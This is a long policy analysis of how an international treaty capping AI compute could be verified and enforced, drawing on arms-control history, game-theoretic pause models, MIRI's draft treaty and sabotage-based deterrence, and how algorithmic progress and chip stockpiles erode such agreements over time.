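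That reply is weaker for AI than for missiles because it assumes that a country that discovers cheating late can still defend itself, which may not be true against superintelligence. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far in claiming that computing time cannot be subject to inspections or ceilings, since inspectors can count chips and a treaty can cap how many a country runs. They also offer no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI treaty, and cite only its record on trade agreements and the general behavior of authoritarian states.

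### Did inspections make the treaties last?

How long a treaty lasts is a poor guide to what inspections achieve. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than fifty years without inspections, but for much of that time it failed to stop the largest biological weapons program in history. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years with only satellites to verify compliance, while New START lasted only fifteen, with on-site inspections for the first nine.

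Comparing inspected treaties with uninspected ones would be misleading even if there were many more of them. Suppose 100 pairs of states with good relations and 100 pairs with bad relations each sign a treaty, and inspections have no effect. Treaties last in 80 percent of the friendly pairs and 20 percent of the hostile ones. Seventy friendly pairs accept inspections, but only ten hostile pairs do. In this example, 72.5 percent of inspected treaties would last, compared with 35 percent of uninspected ones, only because friendly pairs accept inspections more often.

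| | Treaties | Treaties that last | Share that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| with inspections | 80 | 56 + 2 = 58 | 73% |
| without inspections | 120 | 24 + 18 = 42 | 35% |

Inspections could appear to double a treaty's chance of lasting even if they had no effect, because states choose which treaties to verify and may choose the ones they already wish to keep. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the arms race for his own reasons, and START took effect after the country had collapsed.

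The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a clear example of states promising what they already wanted. President Bush had announced the American cuts before the two sides signed, so the treaty mostly recorded what Washington already planned to do. It had no verification system of its own and lasted until New START replaced it.

Selection can also make inspections look less effective than they are. States insist on inspections most when they distrust each other, so the inspected treaties may be the ones that were already most likely to break. The record also leaves out agreements that rivals never reached, such as a complete ban on nuclear tests in the early 1960s, which failed partly because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections.

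Two treaties help show how much inspections matter, because their inspections stopped while their limits stayed in force. Under New START, Russia apparently made no large increase in its deployed warheads during the nearly five years without inspections up to the end of 2024, which suggests that something other than inspections was restraining it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. Under the INF Treaty, inspections stopped in 2001, and Russia was testing a banned missile by the end of the decade. But Russian leaders had come to dislike that treaty, and inspectors might not have seen the tests anyway.

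Inspections probably did little to keep a government in a treaty after it had lost interest, but they did help governments that wanted the limits to resist their own suspicions. A military plans for the worst case when it cannot see its rival's arsenal, as the US Air Force did during the missile race of the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service describes the final judgment about compliance as political rather than technical. Leaders have to decide whether ambiguous evidence matters, and they may read the same evidence differently when relations get worse.

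### The closest match for compute

The Chemical Weapons Convention resembles a compute treaty more closely than the missile treaties do. Its inspectors visit private companies that make legal products with equipment and materials a weapons program could also use, and they have to protect those companies' trade secrets. They can verify that a state destroys what it declares, but finding out whether the declaration is complete is harder. Inspectors would have the same difficulty with a hidden stock of chips as they had with the chemicals Syria hid.

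Which arms treaty a compute cap most resembles depends on its threshold. A cap that affected only the largest data centers would be more like START, because inspectors would count big objects in known places. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would make a treaty more like the ban on biological weapons, where a violation can fit into an ordinary building and outsiders may need a defector to find it. Chips are easier to monitor than chemicals or germs in one way, because nearly all of them come from a few plants where inspectors could stand at the gate, as they did at Votkinsk.

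The stakes are also different with AI. Syria's undeclared weapons killed many people, but they could not give Syria power over the countries that had sent the inspectors. The inspectors began doubting Syria's declaration in 2014 and still had not settled their questions when Assad fell ten years later. If a secret AI project needed only a year, governments would have to decide what to do long before inspectors could prove anything.

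## What happens after a violation is found?

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate over a nuclear test ban focused too much on how to detect violations. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), he argued that even very good inspections won't deter a state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response to its cheating. The injured country has to be able and willing to act on what inspectors find.

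A year earlier, in the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had considered four reactions: an outcry from world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected world opinion to achieve little because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured government might care more about other policies than about punishing the cheater.

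Iklé also doubted that restoring the old military balance would do much to deter cheating. He called the cheater's position "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a country that cheats undetected gains an advantage, while one that is caught ends up where it would have been without a treaty. He wanted countries to show in advance that they would respond to a violation by going further than restoring the balance, spending more on defense and risking a faster arms race.

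Losing a compute treaty is itself a penalty for a state that prefers the treaty to a race. In Gan's model, a country caught cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race, down from 2.5 under the pause. But this penalty deters cheating only if the other country would actually start racing again.

### Would the injured country restart?

A country that discovers cheating can restart its own AI program or keep waiting. Restarting wins back a share of strategic control, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. Gan shows that restarting is the better choice when

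chance of surviving the race × share of control × value of control > extra development cost + added risk of catastrophe × value of survival

In his example, a race has a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the injured country would win half of the control, which is worth 4 in total. The left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2. Restarting costs 0.6 more than waiting and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, and survival is worth 1. The right side is therefore 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The threat to restart is credible because 1.2 is more than 0.8.

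With the other numbers unchanged, the threat stops being credible once a race has more than a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. So a government that fears AI more has more reason to want a treaty but less reason to enforce it this way. Gan also tests much higher risks, based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

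This result depends on Gan's assumption that a country that waits loses control but keeps the full value of its survival. But a government that expected a victorious rival to treat it terribly might restart even at an 80 percent risk. The threat is therefore most believable from a government that fears its rival more than it fears AI.

### A penalty that hurts everyone

Restarting AI development punishes the cheater by bringing back the race the treaty was meant to prevent. In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe rises from 10 percent to 40 percent, and the country that kept its promise loses as much as the one that broke it. Once the cheating is public, both countries would be better off returning to the pause. Gan rules this out by assuming that a secret program always runs to completion. A real program could stop, so the injured government might accept an apology and resume the pause.

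But a cheater that only has to stop has lost nothing by trying. The parties could instead return to the pause and make the cheater pay. If q is the chance of detecting a breakout in time, cheating doesn't pay when

penalty ≥ 0.7 × (1 − q) / q

where 0.7 is the gain from a successful breakout. If q is 32 percent, the minimum that deters in Gan's model, the penalty has to be 1.5, which is as bad as the race. It falls to 0.7 at a 50 percent chance of detection and to 0.08 at 90 percent. With good inspections, the parties could rely on penalties mild enough that they would actually impose them, provided the cheater stops and inspectors can confirm it.

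A renewed race could also be faster than the old one, because chips can pile up during a pause. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, so after two years each country would have 16 times as many chips. By his formula, research at the same level of AI capability would then run four times as fast. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping existing chips and the plants that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

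### Inspections, chips and trade

The mildest response to a suspected violation is to ask questions and look more closely. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the country's AI work, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

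Confiscating chips suits this kind of offense because it limits what the cheater can do next without anyone having to start training. Suppose a country with 10 million declared H100-equivalents hid another 100,000 and had to surrender those plus 500,000 of the declared ones. It would lose 5 percent of its legal capacity, which is expensive but hardly a threat to its security.

Cutting off the supply of new chips works more slowly because the country keeps the ones it has. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips are useful for only a few years, so an embargo would eventually hurt a country that imports them. It would hurt China less because China is building its own supply chain. Their draft treaty restricts sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because a country could build chip plants under the treaty, withdraw, and keep using them for many years.

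Governments can also restrict other trade. Roberts says they have learned since 1961 to aim sanctions more precisely, for example at companies involved in illegal weapons work. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea toward the deal that froze its plutonium production, though North Korea later built a bomb. Roberts also notes that countries may not help punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. East Asian governments, for instance, showed little interest in Iraq's violations. A superintelligence project would threaten everyone, but few countries would give up trade with China or the United States over a few thousand missing chips.

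### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would permit force in response to the most serious violations. A party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions", whether or not the target had signed the treaty. These include hacking the project, seizing its chips and destroying its data centers. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

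Any attack would have to be proportionate and limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker could not use it to take territory or overthrow a government, and would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, and the Executive Council would review the attack.

Scher and colleagues say they made these powers explicit because the threat of force is central to the treaty and written limits could help prevent abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power that lost a data center to a rival's missiles would be under strong pressure to break its promise not to retaliate. Force can also destroy the information a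 treaty depends on. The strikes on Iran, for example, left inspectors unable to locate its enriched uranium.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose sabotage as the main deterrent. They argue that states will break a treaty not backed by the threat of force, and they expect great powers to disable a rival's project before it can produce superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

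States would start by spying, then secretly degrade training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. The last steps would be missile strikes and threats against other targets. To limit the danger, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain these steps in advance, build data centers far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Unlike a renewed race, successful sabotage stops the cheater without starting a second dangerous project.

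Critics doubt that states could see what they need to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), sabotage can work only if rivals can detect some stage of progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis of MIRI has warned that once AI systems do AI research on their own, superintelligence might be only days or weeks away. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger if necessary. They add that frontier data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily. This is a reasonable answer for the largest sites, but under a treaty the likely target is a smaller hidden project, which states would have to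 find before they could sabotage it.

AI development also has no obvious line to enforce. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts it with a nuclear attack, which clearly calls for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can deter too. They note that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. A treaty would help because a compute cap is a line both sides have already accepted.

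Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a country hit by sabotage loses its AI program, which is about what it would lose by stopping voluntarily, so it might as well try to continue. Iklé made the same complaint about restorative measures in another context. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attacks would get more severe if the country persisted, and that protecting the project would take money and time.

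Rehman and colleagues also feared that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that this kind of deterrence works only if the important decision makers already believe in it, and there is always a chance that one of them doesn't know about it. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, not from their proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race also raises the risk of escalation. But if a treaty has already stopped the race, a mistaken attack could start a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

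Two other RAND proposals rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to deter conflict through resilience. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In Gan's example, if better defenses reduced the value of an unanswered breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 32 to 17 percent. Such defenses would help against a modest lead, but perhaps not against superintelligence.

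### False alarms

Every response so far assumes that the accused country really cheated. Suppose that 2 percent of parties cheat in a year, and that a monitor catches 80 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest parties. For every 1,000 parties, 20 would cheat and the monitor would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 honest ones. So 16 of the 65 alarms, or about one in four, would be correct.

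Suppose inspectors follow up each alarm with a visit that has the same error rates as the monitor, and that the two sets of errors are independent.

| | Cheats still under suspicion | Honest parties still under suspicion | Chance that the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the alarm | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| after one follow-up | 128 | 25 | 84% |
| after two follow-ups | 102 | 1 | 99% |

One visit turns a weak suspicion into a strong one. But each visit also clears some real cheats, so after two visits only about half of the 200 would still be under suspicion. A visit that relied on the same faulty sensor as the alarm would add no new evidence.

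If every alarm set off a race, a treaty between two honest countries would probably collapse. At these rates, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If a follow-up visit had to confirm each alarm first, the chance of a false alarm setting off a race would fall to about 5 percent.

The accused country might refuse the visit. A refusal is evidence of cheating, but an honest country might also refuse because it has military secrets to protect. If three-quarters of flagged cheats and a tenth of flagged honest countries refused, 71 percent of refusals would come from cheats.

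How much an alarm proves also depends on what a government already believed. If it thought there was a 20 percent chance that its rival was cheating, the same first alarm would be right four times out of five. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence and reasonably disagree about whether to act. It makes sense to answer a first alarm with steps that are easy to reverse, such as switching off the suspect chips until inspectors have visited, rather than with a missile strike, which can't be reversed.

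### Who decides?

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council judges disputes, and the United States and China each have a veto. The council must also agree by consensus before inspectors can make a challenge inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

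If the council approves a visit, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year unless the council changes the limit.

In practice, the two powers would judge each other's compliance. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give both powers all the data its technical body collects, and let a party take protective action without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues hope disputes will move fast enough that governments wait for a ruling, but accept that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself as it sees fit. The treaty allows five days to answer a complaint, which is fast for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could finish four forbidden training runs in that time.

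Other governments also have to believe the evidence before they will join in sanctions. Roberts describes how American accusations lost credibility with allies. The Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and couldn't persuade critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that arguing about the evidence is more convenient than acting on it. A compute treaty could have inspectors from neutral countries establish the facts, such as how many chip-hours are missing. Governments would still decide on the penalty, but using a veto would be more embarrassing.

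### Recovering from a small violation

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the illegal Soviet radar in Siberia, which Moscow eventually agreed to tear down. A compute treaty could survive a small violation too, especially if a company broke the rules without its government's help. The government could punish the company and report the case itself. Treaty partners should be lenient with governments that do this, because a government that expects the full penalty even if it reports a violation will keep quiet.

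Taking away what the cheater gained is harder. Inspectors can move hidden chips into a declared data center, but they can't confirm that the cheater has deleted every copy of an illegal model. Letting the other side train an equivalent model would restore the balance, but it would also add another model above the cap. That might be acceptable if the illegal run was slightly over MIRI's limit, but not if both governments considered the resulting system dangerous.

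A temporary penalty can deter small violations. In the repeated nuclear build-up described earlier, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year of racing. If it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, it loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 over two years of racing, more than it gained. The two sides could then return to the agreement. With AI, though, two years of racing would leave both with more capable models that they couldn't reliably give up. Confiscating chips and adding inspections would be safer penalties.

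Ignoring small violations to protect the relationship is also risky. A country that hid 10,000 more chips each year would have 100,000 hidden chips after ten years, even if no single year's violation seemed worth a crisis. Small penalties that the parties agreed on in advance would make it easier to respond to each violation, but they would work only while the cheater still wanted the treaty. American countermeasures under New START, for example, did not bring Russia back into compliance.

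## Do agreements become harder to hold as technology advances?

A treaty that works in its first year may fail by its fourth, even if nobody hides additional chips. A secret stock of 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at the training speed assumed in MIRI's thresholds. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year, then after three years the same chips could spend a year training a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began.

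Besides algorithmic progress, growing chip stocks can make agreements harder to hold. Stocks can keep growing while everyone complies, which makes a later breakout faster. Developers are also finding ways to gain capability that a limit on training runs may miss, such as giving a finished model more compute when it answers, or spreading training over many small sites.

### More chips, less time to respond

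Gan's model of an AI pause has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower catches up partly by copying what the leader already knows and partly through its own research. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so the follower relies on its own slower research to close the last of the gap. Gan sets the numbers so that the follower catches up in 12 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

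Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. The leader has to respond before the follower catches up. During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but chips double every six months and the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles every year. A secret program that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, so the leader needs more monitoring to deter it.

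| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

If the response window is shorter than 6.9 months, deterrence costs more than the countries gain from the pause. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. By month 24, the pause minus the cost of monitoring is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from a race, so both would rather race. Plan A's second pause, by comparison, is supposed to last five years.

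A fixed deadline for detecting a breakout can also become too late as a pause goes on. Detection within ten months is soon enough for a breakout that begins at the start of the pause, but one that begins a year later succeeds after 8.6 months.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs to see how long the pause remains worth keeping.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause works |
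|---|---|
| none | 18.9 |
| monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| a response takes one month to organize | 14.8 |
| a response takes two months to organize | 10.9 |
| chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| copying supplies 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
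| the follower has the leader's compute and doesn't rely on copying | never |
| both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

With cheap monitoring, the pause works for as long as the model applies. The example pause lasts 36 months, and a breakout started after month 31.8 would not have time to succeed before the pause ended on schedule.

Shared safety research makes the pause safer. That raises the value of cooperating and reduces the temptation to break out, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

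Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. If the two are equal in capability as well, either can pull ahead immediately, so what matters is how large a lead would decide the contest. If it takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the window d months into the pause is

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. The pause stops working at month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the pause never works at Gan's monitoring price.

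Gan says these dates follow from chosen inputs and aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. When he uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the pause works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With lower risks it fails almost immediately, because there is little to gain from cooperating when racing is fairly safe.

The model also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan's 12 months is also consistent with the AI Futures Project's "more than a decade", because matching a rival that has stopped is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage over one that is still moving.

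Gan assumes that the secret program's compute grows along with the country's chip stock. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a project confined to hidden chips wouldn't get any of that growth. In that case, his result would apply mainly to a country that defeats the monitoring on its declared chips.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

A project on hidden chips would still benefit from algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

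Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the more exact figure of 2.83, or a halving every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a yearly factor of between 2 and 6.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale of capability. As a check, the researchers looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They found annual reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they consider this method quite unreliable because they had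 so little data.

The highest estimate, from a MIRI post of the same month, is a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It is for catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match a capability an existing model already has.

If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 12 × ln(10)/ln(g) months. The last column of the table shows how long a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would take to come within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

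| Fall in required compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Which row applies depends on what a cheater is trying to do. A secret project trying to match a known model can study that model, so the catch-up rate applies, though it is the least certain. A project trying to build the first superintelligence has no such model to study, so the lower rates are probably a better guide.

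Algorithmic progress might also slow under a treaty. Researchers measured these rates while the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales: the switch from an older design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress too, and a project with few chips would gain less than the averages suggest. Some of the evidence is extrapolated, so negotiators shouldn't rely on it.

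Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. They point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Even if a treaty could cope with a steady decline, its parties might get little warning of another such jump.

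### What a training threshold misses

A limit on training FLOP doesn't count the compute a model uses after training. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they run for longer, so a model trained within the limit could become more capable simply by using more chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that this may be manageable if dangerous performance takes a lot of compute, because only large clusters could supply it and inspectors would already be monitoring those. (Barnett works at MIRI and is a co-author of its draft treaty.)

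But the inspectors would also need to know what inference on those clusters is for. A power meter that distinguishes training from inference can't show whether the inference is used to write emails or design a weapon. Barnett suggests detecting forbidden uses or checking that chips run only approved models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult monitoring inference would be, and expect it to get harder as models improve.

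The problem is worst if a model can do AI research, because running it could then produce the algorithmic progress that a treaty tries to slow. Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The parties couldn't solve this by agreeing to delete the model, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and training leaves copies on many chips.

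A developer could use distributed training to combine small clusters that a treaty leaves unmonitored. One cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 24 such clusters could do it in a month. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take two years on 1,000 such clusters, with about $500 million worth of chips. These figures assume that no time is lost sending data between sites, though in practice some would be. Barnett lists a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, so the method already works at a moderate scale.

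MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so this kind of training would already be illegal, but inspectors would still have to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled cheater might disguise it.

### Lowering the thresholds

The obvious response to better methods is to lower the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the United States and China must both approve the change for it to last beyond 30 days. This process is fast enough to handle a sudden discovery, but either country could veto a lower limit that hurt it more than its rival.

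The technical body would decide when to act by examining the permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see how capable small models were becoming. The draft's decision to permit these runs is useful because a country that banned all training would have less evidence of how far methods had improved.

As limits fall, they soon affect ordinary computers. If the cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents had to fall threefold a year, it would be about 5 after one year, 2 after two and less than one chip after three. If it had to fall sixfold a year, it would be below one chip within two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. A treaty that began with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, could lower the cap a thousandfold before reaching MIRI's level.

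Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement also gets more expensive as the threshold falls, because more people own enough chips to break the rules. Lowering the legal limit doesn't make small hidden sites easier to find.

### Limiting chip production

A limit on new chips directly addresses the shrinking window in Gan's model. For the two equal rivals, a lead of 12 months is decisive. Because their research speeds up as chips accumulate, they do as much research in those 12 months as they would in 17.3 months (12/ln(2)) at their starting speed. If they froze their chip stocks on the first day, the window would stay at 17.3 months instead of shrinking from 12. If they waited a year, it would stay at 8.7 months. After about 16 months, a freeze would come too late because the window would be shorter than 6.9 months.

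Limiting chips would leave fewer for other uses of AI. MIRI's draft agreement would allow companies to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The limit should apply to total computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because otherwise companies could add capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones. The draft also bans research on more efficient chips, partly because they use less power and would be easier to hide.

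Announcing such a limit in advance could backfire. Barnett warns that states expecting restrictions might stockpile chips first.

A production limit can't stop algorithmic progress from making existing chips more useful, and that progress could outpace the loss of hidden chips as they wear out. Suppose a fifth of a cheater's hidden chips failed each year and couldn't easily be replaced because every new chip was tracked. About half would be left after three years. If algorithmic progress tripled the usefulness of each chip every year, that half would be nearly 14 times as useful as the full stock was at the start.

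### Limiting research

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to slow algorithmic progress itself by restricting research. A technical division would decide which research on training methods and AI chips countries must ban and which may continue under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Governments and scientists have limited dangerous research before. A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapons secret by default, and from 1994 an international center helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Biologists agreed in 1975 to avoid certain experiments with DNA. But nuclear weapons research eventually needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, while some AI research needs only a few people and ordinary computers.

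American and Chinese officials would verify the limits by interviewing researchers in both countries, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

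Tracking a few thousand leading researchers seems possible, and Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit many of them secretly. Scher and colleagues also expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but accept that a small team exploring a new approach might escape detection. Even a large project can stay hidden, as the Soviet germ weapons program did for years. Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking people would achieve much less.

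So inspectors couldn't verify a research ban nearly as well as they could count chips. An imperfect ban would still be useful if it slowed progress. If it halved the rate of progress, all the times in the table of algorithmic progress would double. A tenfold fall in the compute needed, which takes 15 months at the sixfold yearly rate, would take 31.

A ban would do serious harm to science, and governments could misuse the power to track and question researchers. It would also leave honest countries knowing less about what a secret project might have discovered. Plan A's transparency rules let everyone see how quickly the compute requirement is falling, but they also let a secret project copy the published methods. The ban is the better choice for a long halt, when the cheater has no faster legal rivals, but it would have to begin early, because researchers would still know any methods published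 before it.

### Setting an end date

If a treaty becomes less stable with time, the parties could agree to end the pause before the treaty fails. In Gan's main example, an 18-month pause would hold for its full length because the treaty wouldn't fail until month 18.9. A secret program also can't overtake a paused leader that is due to restart before the program would catch up.

A shorter pause leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent after a 12-month pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. For these figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from its rival's project. If the rival's project stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent, so most of the benefit of pausing depends on this assumption.

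A known end date also gives both sides a reason to stockpile chips for the race that may follow. Regular reviews could avoid this if the parties expected to renew the pause, but either could refuse. MIRI would instead keep its halt until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. That removes the fixed end date but leaves the treaty exposed to decades of technical change.

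### Improving the monitoring

Monitoring has to improve as the pause goes on to provide the same protection. In Gan's example, the parties need 0.25 findings a month at the start of the pause to catch 95 percent of breakouts in time, and 0.52 a month two years later. If monitoring stayed at its original level, the chance of catching a breakout in time would fall to 76 percent by then.

Technology can help inspectors as well as cheaters. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist secret tampering by a state. They think adding such features to existing chips could take another one or two years if inspectors knew where the chips were. As companies replaced old chips, new ones with built-in monitoring could eventually make up most of the declared stock. That would make inspections cheaper, and in Gan's example, halving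 their cost extends the pause by more than a year. But even two years of development is longer than 18.9 months, so governments would need to start the work before they signed the treaty.

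## Would rival states sign and admit inspectors?

Better monitoring equipment is useful only if governments let their rivals install it. A government could refuse because inspectors would learn too much, or because it expects to win the AI race and doesn't want it to stop.

Most rival states have refused to sign arms control treaties and admit inspectors, and they arm largely without agreed limits. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states pay for arms races when a treaty could give them the same balance of power for less. They argue that fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a state can make cheating visible by admitting enough inspectors. Their explanation is that inspectors also see things they did not come to check.

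### The secrets inspectors would see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the other side would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. Suppose a treaty needs a 60 percent chance of detection, but any access that gives more than a 40 percent chance would also show the rival where to strike. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both sides.

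The maximum exists because each side has its own best way of breaking the agreement. The monitoring side can exploit what it has learned, and the monitored side can expel the inspectors and arm. An agreement is possible only if

value of exploiting the access + value of expelling inspectors and arming ≤ total value of the agreement

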